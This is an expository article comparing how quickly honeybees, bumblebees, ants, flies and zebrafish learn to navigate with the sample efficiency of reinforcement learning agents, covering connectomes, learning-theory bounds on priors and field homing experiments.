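# Sample efficiency in small animal brains and in machine learning

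## Small brains, learning machines and the gap between them

A honeybee can find its way back to its hive after a single orientation flight, a short looping flight in which it looks back at the entrance before it leaves. Some artificial agents have trained for billions of steps to navigate by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward signal. Each step is one observation and one action.

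Sample efficiency is a measure of how little experience a learner needs to reach a stated level of performance. Comparing the number of flights a bee needs with the number of steps a machine needs doesn't directly give the size of the gap between them, because a flight and a step are different units and a bee starts life with a nervous system that evolution has shaped over millions of years. Judging the gap also requires some knowledge of both kinds of learner.

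### The animals and their brains

Much of what biologists know about insect navigation comes from bees and ants, because they are central-place foragers, animals that search for food over a wide area and must carry it back to a fixed nest. Lochner and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reinforcement learning as a robotics-inspired framework for insect navigation* that the whole colony's survival depends on the foragers getting home. Fruit flies and zebrafish have no nest to return to, but they do well in laboratories, and their brains are small enough for researchers to map neuron by neuron. Zebrafish larvae are also transparent, so researchers can record their brain activity with a microscope.

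FlyWire, a consortium of laboratories that corrects AI reconstructions of electron-microscope images, has mapped the brain of one adult female fruit fly. It contains 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses, the contacts where one neuron passes signals to another. Such a map of neurons and their connections is called a connectome. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes a newer connectome from a male fly, with over 166,000 neurons. The higher count includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord. A preprint of the same work, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025), sorts the male's neurons into 11,691 types, an average of about fourteen neurons per type.

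Counts also depend on the method. Raji and Potter (2021), in *The number of neurons in Drosophila and mosquito brains*, broke fly brains down and counted the cells instead of tracing them in images. They found about 199,000 neurons, some 43 per cent more than FlyWire. Researchers at the University of Arizona used a similar technique, blending the brains of bees, wasps and ants into a "soup" of cell nuclei. According to Stolte (2021), in *'Bug Brain Soup' Expands Menu for Scientists Studying Animal Brains*, a desert harvester ant had around 90,000 brain cells. Ants have fewer than bees and wasps, probably because they do not fly and need less brain for vision and flight control.

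The honeybee's brain is several times larger, though still under a cubic millimetre. Giurfa (2025), in *Cognitive neuroscience and miniature brains*, estimates that it has roughly one million neurons, while Pfeffer and Wolf (2020), in *Arthropod spatial cognition*, give about 810,000 for a worker. *Insect-Inspired Navigation Algorithm for an Aerial Agent Using Satellite Imagery* gives an estimate of a billion synapses.

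The zebrafish brain grows greatly after hatching. *A comparative analysis of Danionella cerebrum and zebrafish* (Lindemann, Kalix and colleagues, 2022) gives about 100,000 neurons for the larva, roughly as many as an ant has, and about 10 million cells for the adult. The adult figure includes cells of all kinds, so the number of neurons is lower. The 187,053 cell bodies in Harvard University's connectome of a seven-day-old larva also outnumber the neurons in its brain, because the connectome covers the spinal cord and ganglia too.

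For comparison, a human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Neuron counts are a poor guide to cognitive ability. As Pfeffer and Wolf note, a larger body needs more sensory and motor neurons regardless of the animal's cognitive ability, and neuron density and wiring also matter.

### How an insect finds its way home

An insect can use path integration to get home from a place it has never visited before. As it moves, it adds up its own movements to keep a running estimate of the direction and distance home. If an ant walks 30 metres east and then 40 metres north, the nest is 50 metres away, about 37 degrees west of due south, and the ant can walk straight there instead of retracing its path. In general, if leg *i* of the trip has length *d*ᵢ and direction *θ*ᵢ, the vector home is −Σ *d*ᵢ(cos *θ*ᵢ, sin *θ*ᵢ).

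According to *Path integration and optic flow in flying insects*, the method's great advantage is that it works in completely unfamiliar surroundings, where there are no known landmarks. Its weakness is that every small error in direction or distance stays in the running total, so the estimate drifts as the trip gets longer.

View memory makes up for the drift once the insect knows the area. Bees, wasps and ants form lasting visual memories of places and use them to steer back. *Updating an allocentric goal from lateralised egocentric visual memories* describes these memories as egocentric, meaning that the insect stores a scene as it looked from the direction it was facing and has to face that way again to recognise it. An ant dragging heavy food backwards along a familiar route no longer recognises the route, and lost insects turn and scan in several directions until a view matches one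 they remember.

This explains why a departing bee turns round. On its learning flight (ants make learning walks) it can store views of the surroundings while facing the nest, and on a later trip it can go forward when a view is familiar. The current view also matches a stored one better as the insect gets closer to where it stored it, so the insect can steer by improving the match. None of this requires a map. Lochner and colleagues quote a common description of an animal without a map, which is that it "knows where to go rather than where it is". Biologists have long disputed whether insects have something more map-like.

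*Insect-Inspired Navigation Algorithm* gives an upper limit on the number of views a bee might have to store. A forager that lived for 60 days, never slept and took in 60 images a second would see 311,040,000 views. A bee's billion synapses are at least the right order of magnitude for storing that many, and no real bee needs to keep every view.

The view memories are stored in the mushroom bodies, paired structures that link sensory patterns to reward and punishment. They are a large part of the bee's brain, with about 340,000 neurons by Pfeffer and Wolf's figures. How they work is clearest for smell. Giurfa recounts that signals about an odour pass from the antennae to the mushroom bodies, where few of the Kenyon cells, the main cell type, respond to any one odour. This sparseness helps to keep the memory of one odour from overwriting another. Learning changes how the Kenyon cells respond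 to an odour that came with sugar. When experimenters cooled the mushroom bodies five to seven minutes after a single training trial, the bees forgot what they had learned.

The reward signal arrives by a separate pathway. In the honeybee, a single neuron called VUMmx1 responds to sugar and sends branches to the mushroom bodies. In 1993 the neurobiologist Martin Hammer artificially activated this neuron just after a bee had smelled an odour, without giving it any sugar. The bee learned the odour as if it had been fed. When he activated the neuron before presenting the odour, the bee did not learn it.

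The central complex, a region in the middle of the insect brain, tracks heading and steers the insect towards a goal direction. Hulse, Haberkern and colleagues (2021), in *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs*, mapped the fly's version, which has about 3,000 neurons, or about two per cent of FlyWire's total. In one ring-shaped part, "compass neurons" represent the fly's heading as a bump of activity that moves round the ring when the fly turns. The bump persists even without visual input, because the neurons in the circuit keep one another active.

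Path integration needs only a compass and a measure of speed. Lochner and colleagues model how the bee's central complex could do it. Its compass cells represent heading along eight directions, 45 degrees apart. A second group of cells receives a speed signal, which the bee gets from the flow of the scene across its eyes, and the current heading determines how much of that signal each cell adds to its running total. Together the totals represent a vector home, so the circuit gets the result of the ant's trigonometry without explicit trigonometric steps.

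Hulse and colleagues also found pathways from the mushroom body into the central complex, through which learned values could affect steering. The layout of the central complex varies little between species. In *A projectome of the bumblebee central complex*, Sayre and colleagues traced more than 1,300 neurons in a bumblebee and found key features nearly identical to the fly's, although bumblebees, unlike flies, return to a nest. Much of this circuitry therefore evolved before bees used it to forage from a nest.

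### How reinforcement learning works

In reinforcement learning (RL), a learner called the agent interacts with its surroundings in a loop. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image, and takes an action, such as turning left or moving a short way forward. The surroundings change in response, and the agent receives a reward, a number that is positive for success, negative for punishment and very often zero. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it observes.

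Training searches for the policy that collects the most reward over time, measured as the expected value of *r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …, where *r*ₜ is the reward *t* steps from now and the discount factor *γ*, slightly below one, makes later rewards count for less. With *γ* at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent as much as the same reward now.

In modern systems the policy is usually an artificial neural network whose connection strengths start out random. The agent tries actions, and the training algorithm adjusts the strengths to make the actions that led to more reward more likely. Nobody tells the agent what the right action would have been, which is a large part of why RL can take so much experience. If the only reward comes from reaching a door at the far end of a building, an untrained agent may wander for thousands of steps without reward, and until it finds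 the door it has very little to learn from.

Roboticists long avoided part of this difficulty by dividing the task. A conventional program builds a map from the sensor readings and locates the robot on it, a technique called simultaneous localization and mapping, and a planner or learned policy then only has to choose a route. End-to-end learning, which has become more common, removes the separate mapping program. A single network turns camera images into actions, and any representation of space it uses has to form during training. Unless its designers supply a compass or position sensor, such an agent starts without anything like the fly's ring of compass neurons.

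Most of the training takes place in simulation. A program computes what the agent would see, moves it, registers collisions and gives the reward. Simulated steps take little compute and can run much faster than real time, and many copies of the agent can gather experience at once without breaking anything. Running a billion steps is then mostly a matter of having enough computing power, so engineers have less need than a bee does to make do with little experience. A billion steps is also more than three times the 311 million scenes that the sleepless bee would see in its life.

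Like an RL agent, a bee that learns which odour brings sugar is learning from reward, and its VUMmx1 neuron plays roughly the same role as the agent's reward signal. Lochner and colleagues propose specific connections by which the mushroom body could carry out simple RL algorithms. These connections are hypothetical, but the proposal gives more reason to think the two kinds of learning are related.

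### What might explain the gap

Lochner and colleagues, who work in biology and computer science at the University of Freiburg, call the performance of bees "unrivaled by any artificial system" in training efficiency and in generalization, the ability to handle situations that differ from training. They find this especially impressive given how little computing capacity a bee has. However, their paper is theoretical and takes this claim as a premise, so the claim still needs testing.

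It also conflates needing little memory and computation with needing little experience. Small robots lag behind bees in what they can do with limited hardware. *Efficient robot navigation inspired by honeybee learning flights* describes the previous state of the art as a tiny flying robot that navigated an area of 4 by 5 metres with 500 kilobytes of memory, while honeybees range over kilometres. But a robot could need very little computing power and still need a great deal of experience, or the other way round.

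Three main factors could explain a gap between the amounts of experience that animals and machines need to learn. The first is innate priors, if evolution has already supplied most of what an animal needs to know and a young bee only has to learn the particulars of its own hive and landscape. Karl von Frisch, who discovered that bees tell each other about food by dancing, held a strong version of this view, writing in 1962 that bees' actions are "mainly governed by instinct". The second is brain architecture, if the circuits and learning rules of the mushroom body and central complex extract more from each experience than artificial networks do. The third is the experience itself, because an animal gets a rich, continuous stream through several senses and chooses much of it, as a bee does when it turns back to look at the nest.

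These explanations can all be partly true, and priors are hard to separate from architecture because evolution also built the wiring. But they have quite different implications for forecasts of AI progress. If bees learn efficiently because of a circuit or learning rule that engineers could copy, somebody may find it, and training that now takes billions of steps could soon take far fewer. The fly's wiring diagram is already public, which makes the search easier. If the efficiency comes from a very long evolutionary history, developers would first have to supply an equivalent, most likely through long training on many different tasks, and the speed of a bee's learning would be weak evidence that a shortcut exists. If the quality of experience matters most, the gains would come from better simulators and from agents that choose better what to look at. Engineers can already work on both, and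 these gains would more likely arrive in stages than all at once.

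## What counts as a sample, and what counts as a prior

Measuring the gap and testing the three explanations for it both require careful definitions. A "sample", for example, can mean a whole flight or a hundredth of a second of flight.

### Sample efficiency, compute, time and final performance

A figure for sample efficiency is meaningful only with a stated task, level of performance and unit of experience. Learning theorists formalize the idea as sample complexity, which *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (Li, Zhang and Arora, 2020) defines as the smallest number *n* such that, for every version of the task under study, *n* samples bring the learner's error rate down to ε or less with probability at least 1 − δ. The smaller *n* is, the more sample-efficient the learner.

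Experimenters can set a target level of performance and count the experience each learner needs to reach it, as *RL-IF* (2026) does with thresholds at 90, 95 and 100 per cent of a standard algorithm's best score. They can also give each learner the same amount of experience and compare the scores. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), which introduced the agent EfficientZero, gives each agent 100,000 steps of an old video game, or about two hours of play.

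Compute efficiency is how few arithmetic operations a learner needs to reach a given level of performance, and designers can often improve sample efficiency by using more compute. Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023), in *Bigger, Better, Faster*, trained an agent on 26 Atari games for 100,000 steps each. The earlier agent DQN updates its network once every four steps, while the newer agent replays stored experience to make eight updates per step, 32 times as many. It beat the human benchmark on their summary score after less than two hours of play per game, but the training took about six hours on a graphics processor. EfficientZero had scored about the same from the same amount of play, so its sample efficiency was similar, but it took at least four times as long to run, so its compute efficiency was much lower.

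Ranking algorithms by elapsed time instead of by number of samples can reverse the order. Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, compared three algorithms on 18 simulated control tasks. PPO makes a few updates from each batch of experience and then discards it. SAC keeps old experience and goes on learning from it, and TD-MPC2 also learns a model of its surroundings to plan with. SAC and TD-MPC2 generally needed fewer steps, but PPO ran many copies of the simulation at once and often had a good policy sooner. A bee can't run copies of itself, so more samples always take it more time.

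Final performance, the level a learner reaches after long training, is different from how quickly it learns. An agent that learns from rewards summed over many steps ahead improves quickly but ends up worse than one that sums over fewer steps, so Schwarzer and colleagues cut the number from ten to three as training went on. A comparison with an easy target favours learners that start fast, and an animal getting home is often an easy target.

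### How the unit sets the size of the gap

Suppose a bee makes one five-minute learning flight, in five loops, and sees 100 separate images a second. Suppose also that an artificial agent needs a billion steps to learn a comparable task. These numbers are all invented for illustration.

| Unit for the bee | Bee's samples | Agent's steps for each bee sample |
|---|---|---|
| Trial | 1 | 1,000,000,000 |
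| Loop | 5 | 200,000,000 |
| Image | 30,000 | about 33,000 |

The gap is 30,000 times smaller in the bottom row than in the top one, although the bee and the agent are the same in both. The top row compares a whole flight with single steps, which is hard to defend. Comparing images with steps is closer to like-for-like, since a step also contains one observation. Comparing trials with trials would also be fair. If each of the agent's attempts lasted 500 steps, the agent made two million attempts and the bee made one.

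Two images a hundredth of a second apart are nearly identical, so counting each as a separate sample can be misleading. Statisticians face the same problem with any data that arrive in sequence. In *Nearly Instance-Optimal Parameter Recovery from Many Trajectories via Hellinger Localization*, Shekhtman, Zhou and colleagues (2025) consider *m* independent sequences of *T* data points each. The most cautious count is *m*, one sample per sequence. If data points more than about κ steps apart are nearly independent, where κ is called the mixing time, standard results give an effective count of *mT*/κ. Shekhtman and colleagues prove that for several kinds of statistical model the effective count is the full *mT*, provided that each sequence keeps supplying new information about the quantity being estimated.

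For the invented flight, *m* is 1 and *T* is 30,000. If the bee's view became unrelated to its earlier view after about two seconds, κ would be 200 images and the flight would count as roughly 150 samples. Nobody has a well-founded estimate of κ for a real bee, so the count could be anywhere from one to tens of thousands.

Machine learning papers also count samples in different units. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) lists Atari scores at 400,000 environment steps, which equal 100,000 agent steps because the agent chooses an action only once every four frames. DQN's usual training run was 200 million frames, or about 925 hours of play. The newer agents therefore use 500 times less experience, not the 2,000 times less that results from mistakenly dividing DQN's frames by agent steps.

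### How a prior does the work of data

A prior is whatever a learner brings to a task that makes some solutions likelier before it has any experience of that task. One simple bound from learning theory shows how a prior can replace data. It applies to a learner that chooses among a finite number of candidate rules, and University of Illinois' *Lecture 24* (2025) proves it in a few lines:

*m* ≥ (1/ε)(ln|*H*| + ln(1/δ))

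Here *m* is a number of samples sufficient for learning, and |*H*| is the number of candidate rules, or hypotheses, in the set *H*. The learner picks any rule that agrees with every sample. ε is the highest error rate tolerated on new cases, δ is the tolerated probability of picking a rule with a higher error rate, and ln is the natural logarithm.

The proof bounds the probability that some rule with error above ε fits all *m* samples. Such a rule gets a single random sample right with probability below 1 − ε, and all *m* right with probability below (1 − ε)^*m*, which is at most e^(−ε*m*). There are at most |*H*| such rules, so the probability that any of them fits all the samples is at most |*H*|e^(−ε*m*). Setting this equal to δ and solving for *m* gives the bound.

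Suppose a bee has to learn a rule for whether to fly on or turn at any view, and the answers to 20 yes-or-no questions about the landscape determine which rule is right. There are then 2^20 possible rules, about a million. With ε at 0.1 and δ at 0.05, ln|*H*| is 13.86 and ln(1/δ) is 3.00, so about 169 samples are enough. If evolution has already settled 15 of the 20 questions, only 2^5, or 32, rules remain. ln|*H*| then falls to 3.47 and about 65 samples are enough, so this prior reduces the number of samples needed by about 104.

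Lecture notes from the University of Washington express the same bound in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Each unsettled bit adds ln 2/ε samples, which is about 7 when ε is 0.1 and about 70 when it is 0.01. In the example, the prior ruled out all but one in 32,768 candidates but cut the samples by a factor of only 2.6. A gap of many thousand times between two learners therefore needs a difference of very many bits. A small network with 31,250 adjustable connection strengths, stored at 32 bits each, has a million bits to settle, so the bound is about 6.9 million samples when ε is 0.1. Real networks often need far fewer, because the bound is a number that is always enough, not the number a particular learner needs.

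The bound holds only if one of the candidate rules is exactly right. If evolution settled one of the 15 questions wrongly, the bee could not learn the right rule from any amount of data. The Illinois lecture also covers the case where no rule is perfect and the learner wants the best one. The factor 1/ε becomes 1/(2ε²) and ln(1/δ) becomes ln(2/δ), so the example needs about 878 samples for 2^20 rules and 358 for 2^5. These are enough for every rule's error rate on the samples to be within 0.1 of its true rate.

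The bound also requires samples that are independent random draws from one fixed source, and later tests must come from the same source, according to lecture notes from the Indian Institute of Science. A moving animal fits these conditions badly because its successive views resemble one another and what it sees next depends on what it just did. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain that this dependence on past actions breaks the usual assumptions and often leads to poor performance in practice. A bee that makes one wrong turn may find itself among views unlike any it has learned. It also gets only an occasional reward, not a correct answer for each view. Reinforcement learning agents have the same problems, so for both kinds of learner the bound is a guide to how priors and data trade off, but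 it can't predict how many flights or steps either will need.

### Where prior, architecture and experience meet

In this comparison, architecture means the wiring and learning rules that turn experience into changed behaviour. Experience is the stream of observations, actions and rewards that a learner gets once we start counting samples. Architecture, experience and priors are hard to keep separate when these definitions are applied to particular cases.

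A convolutional network encodes a prior in its architecture. It applies the same small filter across an image, which builds in the assumptions that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. A fully connected network links every input to every unit and has neither assumption built in. Li and colleagues constructed a task on which the convolutional prior provably reduces the number of samples needed. The learner receives *d* random numbers and must say whether the squares of the first half add up to more than the squares of the second half. A convolutional network can learn this from a number of samples that stays constant as *d* grows, while a fully connected network trained with the usual methods needs a number that grows at least in proportion to *d*².

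A wide enough fully connected network can represent any function that a convolutional network can. But standard training treats the input the same way after any rotation that mixes its values together, so the fully connected network needs extra samples to learn that the original arrangement matters. The prior depends on both the architecture and the training algorithm, so it makes no sense to ask whether the prior or the architecture explains how fast such a network learns.

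Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that much of what is innate in animals may be learning mechanisms that contain little specific knowledge. The line between the two is especially unclear for navigation. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) allows that the brain's machinery for navigating in two dimensions could count as a prior about how to learn or as a prior about the world.

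A bee's learning flight involves both a prior and experience. The urge to turn and look back is innate, and the views the bee collects by doing so are data. The bee learns so much from one flight partly because this instinct leads it to collect the right views, not only because of its memory. The measured benefit of the instinct depends on the unit. It makes the bee more efficient per flight, but more efficient per image only if the images are better than those a bee without the instinct would see.

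A robot that steers towards a radio beacon on its base gets home on its first attempt without any samples, but it has learned nothing. *On the Measure of Intelligence* describes this as obtaining skill through priors. Developers can also obtain skill through data, for instance with a lookup table that holds a response for almost any situation in a video game. The paper proposes judging a system by how efficiently it gains new skill, given its priors, its experience and how far the test departs from what it has met before. An ant that walks straight home from its first long trip by path integration may likewise have learned hardly anything about the landscape, so counting the trip as one-trial learning could overstate the ant's sample efficiency. Experimenters can avoid this error by testing naive animals first and crediting learning only with the improvement.

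Training can produce something like the beacon robot. Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, studied meta-learning, in which training over many tasks is meant to produce an agent that learns new ones quickly. They got either an agent that learned or one with a fixed behaviour that ignored new information, depending on how uncertain the environment was, how complex the task was and how long the agent lived. Hard-wiring made sense for behaviours that always work and for those too complex to learn in one lifetime.

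The brain structure an animal has at birth need not come directly from its genes. Before birth or hatching, waves of spontaneous activity sweep across the retina of many animals. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026), in *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, trained transformers, general-purpose networks without the built-in assumptions of convolutional networks, on up to 160,000 simulated images of such waves. The networks became sensitive to edges in their early layers and to shapes in their later ones, as newborn visual systems are. Whether this structure counts as a prior or as experience depends on when we start counting samples. For a task that begins after birth, it is a prior, just as pre-training is a prior for an artificial agent that later learns the layout of a new building.

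### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A factorial experiment could settle most of these disputes. Every learner would face the same navigation task, with the same target performance and the same unit of experience. Eight groups would cover every combination of a bee's priors or a blank start, a bee's wiring or a generic network, and a bee's stream of experience or a randomly chosen one. Comparing two groups that differ in only one factor would show how much that factor changes the number of samples needed.

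The combinations matter because the factors may work together. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a blank learner needs 1,000,000 steps, a good prior alone cuts this to 100,000, and better experience alone cuts it to 500,000. If the two acted independently, combining them would cut it to 50,000. If the experiment instead gave 5,000, each would be making the other more effective, and there would be no single correct way to divide the gap between them.

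In *Parallel development of social behavior in biological and artificial fish*, McGraw, Lee and Wood (2024) ran parts of this design in simulation. They raised artificial zebrafish in virtual copies of the tanks used for real ones. The artificial fish learned by RL, with a reward for curiosity, and came to prefer companions of the colour they had grown up with, as real zebrafish do. Cutting the curiosity reward to a thousandth of its strength weakened the preference, and raising the fish alone nearly eliminated it. The study varied an innate drive and an experience separately, but it tested only social behaviour and did not change the wiring. It also doesn't show how quickly the artificial fish learned relative to real ones, because the researchers matched 20 points in the artificial fish's training to 20 days of the real fish's lives without equating the amount of experience.

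Wiring is hard to vary on its own, even in a computer model. Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, trained a network with the wiring of the fly's visual system to judge the direction of a moving edge. After five training updates its error was 0.514, against 0.698 for a randomly wired network. But both networks had started from connection strengths already trained on the fly's wiring, so the comparison tested a learned prior as well as the architecture. When both started from the same random strengths, the difference vanished. There was also no difference against a stricter control, which rewired the network but kept each neuron's number of incoming and outgoing connections. The null result is limited because Dhiman compared the networks after only five and ten updates and rewired at most a third of the connections.

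Two other studies found an advantage over the same type of control. In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026), a network with the fly's wiring learned to copy expert walking movements in fewer updates than rewired, random and conventional networks. Cho, Kang and Kim (2026), in *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*, kept the fly's wiring fixed and trained one number per connection. Their network reached 92.77 per cent accuracy on addition problems it had not seen, compared with 67.93 per cent for rewired versions. The gain in accuracy is large, but it measures final performance. None of the three studies tested navigation.

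The full experiment cannot be done on living animals. A bee's priors and its wiring come from the same genome, so an experimenter cannot remove one and leave the other intact. Cooling the mushroom bodies disrupts learning along with any prior stored in the same circuit, and a bee with randomly rewired neurons would not fly. Experience is also hard to hold fixed, because a bee chooses where to look, and any change to its brain may change those choices and therefore the data it receives.

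Researchers can control a chick's environment from hatching, which is not possible from birth for most newborn animals, according to *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023). For *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (2021), researchers raised newborn chicks in a chamber that displayed a single object, recorded what an agent would see while moving through a virtual copy of it, and trained convolutional networks on the recordings. They concluded that the learning gap between animals and machines is smaller than it appears. But the networks had built-in assumptions about images and the chicks had their own innate priors, so the study matched their experience but not their priors or wiring. Controlling the environment from hatching also leaves out some of a chick's earlier experience, since its retina already produces waves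 of activity inside the egg.

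## How quickly insects and fish learn to find their way

Biologists usually report learning speed as a number of trials, but one trial may be an eight-minute flight over farmland and another may be fifteen seconds of green light in a tank. Studies also differ in what they count as success. It is easier for a bee to reach its hive after an hour of searching than to fly straight there.

### Getting home after one flight

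To find out what a honeybee learned on its first flight, researchers catch it when it returns and release it somewhere else. Because the bee did not fly to the release site itself, it can't use path integration to get home and has to recognise something it saw on the earlier flight. Capaldi and Dyer (1999), in *The Role of Orientation Flights on Homing Performance in Honeybees*, describe how the biologist Becker used this method in 1958. After a single flight, many bees got home from up to 700 metres away. The lines that Capaldi and Dyer fitted to Becker's figures imply that about 44 per cent of young bees returned from 300 metres and about 25 per cent from 500 metres. For foragers that knew a different landscape and had made one flight in the new one, the figures were about 79 and 55 per cent.

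Becker counted only how many bees came back, and a bee can get home by wandering until it sees the hive. Capaldi and Dyer therefore also recorded the compass direction in which each bee vanished from sight. They compared three groups. The first-flight bees had grown up indoors and never been outside. The "reorienting" foragers had foraged around a site eight kilometres away before the researchers moved their hive. The residents came from a colony that had foraged in the test area for at least two weeks. Bees in the first two groups made one flight, averaging 8.4 minutes for the first-flight bees and 9.6 minutes for the reorienting foragers. Capaldi and Dyer then released the bees one at a time at six sites, none with a view of the hive. They got a usable direction for 45 per cent of 3,055 releases.

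From two sites with a view of the landmarks around the hive, all three groups set off towards home. Where woods or a hill hid those landmarks, the first-flight bees did not head home. They left a site 165 metres from the hive in random directions, and tended to fly east from one 70 metres from the hive. The reorienting foragers headed home from both of these sites but not from the most distant one, and the residents headed home from every site. After one flight, the young bees knew what the neighbourhood of the hive looked like, but not how to reach it from places where it was out of sight.

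A control experiment showed that nothing else in the landscape was drawing bees to the hive. Capaldi and Dyer released 91 foragers from another colony at one of the sites, and only one turned up near the test hive. They also measured how quickly each bee got home, but speed is a poor guide to how much a bee knows, because first-flight bees returned from the sites near the hive faster than residents that knew the whole area.

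Later researchers used harmonic radar, which picks up a small transponder on the bee's back, to follow the whole journey. Degen, Kirbach and colleagues (2016), in *Honeybees Learn Landscape Features during Exploratory Orientation Flights*, first took 14 bees that had never been outside and released them 65 to 253 metres from the hive. The bees searched for an hour on average, and none got home. Two flew over the hive without stopping. Becker had found that some inexperienced bees could return from less than 100 metres, so the two studies' results conflict at very short distances.

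After one short flight within 30 metres of the hive, bees succeeded in 11 of 13 homing attempts. After one longer flight, 33 bees succeeded in 40 of 50 attempts. Bees released in the area they had explored came home faster and by straighter paths than the others. But 25 of the 40 successful attempts started outside that area, and those bees mostly had to search first. Degen and colleagues estimated that a bee could find the hive from any direction once it came within about 72 metres of the hive or about 100 metres of its earlier flight path.

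Weather had a large effect, with 5 of 12 attempts succeeding in cold, windy or sunless conditions and 35 of 38 in good conditions. Capaldi and Dyer also saw a possible effect of weather, though they hadn't planned to test it. One group of young bees made their only earlier flight under complete cloud, and the sun came out before they were released at a distant site. Of the 37 bees, three reached the hive and 30 returned to the release point. The change in the sky may have confused them, but one group on one day isn't enough evidence to be sure.

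Experienced foragers learn more from one flight than young bees do, perhaps because they have already calibrated their sun compass and their sense of distance flown. They may also collect more data per flight. Capaldi and Dyer doubted that an extra 1.2 minutes in the air could explain the difference. But Degen, Hovestadt and colleagues (2018), in *Exploratory behavior of re-orienting foragers differs from other flight patterns of honeybees*, found that foragers usually explored several directions on one long flight and flew farther in total than young bees, which typically explore one narrow sector. So at least part of the foragers' advantage per flight comes from longer and more varied flights.

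### How bumblebees find food and build routes

A foraging bumblebee has to find flowers as well as its way home, and unlike a honeybee it can't learn where they are from a nestmate's dance. In *The Ontogeny of Bumblebee Flight Trajectories*, Osborne, Smith and colleagues (2013) used radar to track 38 flights by workers from one colony in Hertfordshire. Most first flights began with small arcs at the nest entrance, followed by larger loops that each returned to the nest. The median was three loops, with a range of zero to six, and the median first flight went no more than 33 metres from the nest. Foragers that had made more than six trips reached 291 metres, flew twice as fast, and went out and back almost in a straight line. Each bee was tracked only once, so the study compares different bees and does not show any one bee improving.

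Osborne and colleagues also watched marked bees at the nest entrance. Seven of 30 bees had brought back pollen within three trips, and 27 had done so within ten. A bee that brings back pollen has found flowers and come home again, but it may have found food earlier, because the observers did not record whether bees had been drinking nectar.

Woodgate, Makinson and colleagues (2016), in *Life-Long Radar Tracking of Bumblebees*, followed four bees on every flight they made, 244 in all. They classed a flight as exploitation if it was a single loop and included a stop at a place where the bee had stopped before, and as exploration otherwise. The bees made three, five, six and eight exploratory flights before their first exploitation flight.

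The four bees then behaved very differently. One settled on a straight route to a flower patch within four flights and used it for six days. It then switched to a nearer patch that it had last visited on its first flight, nine days earlier. It may have remembered the place from that one visit or found it again. Another bee explored on 24 of its 31 flights. The researchers had chosen bees that fed often and regularly in a cage, so these four may have been better foragers than most.

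Linking several feeding places into one route takes much longer. In a second experiment, Woodgate, Makinson and colleagues (2017), in *Continuous Radar Tracking Illustrates the Development of Multi-destination Routes of Bumblebees*, set out five feeders (artificial flowers) in a field and tracked six bees on every foraging bout (a trip from the nest and back), for up to 61 bouts each. All six bees found the two nearest feeders on their first bout. Four had visited all five feeders within four to six bouts, and the other two never did. Those four took 17 to 34 bouts to develop a stable route, usually defined as visiting the feeders in the same order on three consecutive bouts.

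That criterion ignores return visits to feeders the bee has already emptied. If it counted them, no bee would have repeated its route even twice in a row. So the same bees in the same field could be said to need one bout, about five, about 25 or more than 60 to learn the task, depending on what counts as having learned it.

The bees flew an average of 1,016 metres per bout in their first five bouts and 539 in the last five of the first day, while the shortest possible route was 300 metres. Over two-thirds of the reduction came from fewer excursions beyond the feeders. The long early flights were therefore partly a search for other food, and a bee might have made them even if it already knew where the feeders were. Bees tracked for a second day explored more again the next morning, when their average exploratory flight rose from 27 metres per bout to 267. They may have forgotten part of the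 route overnight or been checking whether anything new had come into flower.

In an experiment by Woodgate and colleagues with five feeders, only one bee ever took the shortest route, on 15 of its 47 bouts. In an earlier experiment, which had five feeders in a pentagon and the same minimum distance, all seven bees had found the shortest route. A bee that always flies to the nearest unvisited feeder takes the shortest route around the pentagon. Woodgate and colleagues arranged their feeders so that this habit would make the route longer, but their bees still flew to the nearest or second-nearest feeder most of the time. This bias towards short flights makes bees look like quick learners in the pentagon and poor learners in the later layout.

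### Ants and flies

Ants can learn a whole route from very few trips. *CATER* (2023) presents software that tracks an animal and lays its successive paths over a reconstruction of the terrain. The researchers used it to follow ants walking home from a feeding site. They let each ant carry its food into the nest on the first trip, but on the second they caught it just before it went in, still holding its food, and put it back at the feeding site. Because the ant had already walked home, its running estimate of the way to the nest was close to zero and gave it no direction. These ants do not lay chemical trails either, which left visual memory to guide them.

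After some initial searching, all 14 ants closely retraced the path they had taken on their previous trip. Two walks home were therefore enough to learn the route, and one may be enough, since the researchers didn't test the ants any earlier. Path integration helps explain why ants need so little practice. It gives them a successful route to memorise on their first trip, whereas an untrained artificial agent has to find one by chance.

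Ants learn some routes faster than others. *The Effect of Trail Pheromone and Path Confinement on Learning of Complex Routes in the Ant Lasius niger* reports that garden ants rapidly learn to choose the correct branch at a single fork. They also quickly learn a maze with two forks if the correct turn is the same at both. If they have to turn right at one fork and left at the next, they find the route difficult, though not impossible. Neither the number of forks nor the ants' brains can explain this difference, since both are the same in the two mazes.

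Fruit flies have no nest, so experimenters motivate them to find a place by making everywhere else unpleasant. The test is modeled on the Morris water maze, in which a rodent swims in a pool until it finds a hidden platform and learns to locate it from landmarks around the room. *Coping with Space Neophobia in Drosophila melanogaster* describes a fly version in which the floor is hot except for one cool tile, and flies have to find the tile and remember its location using distant visual cues.

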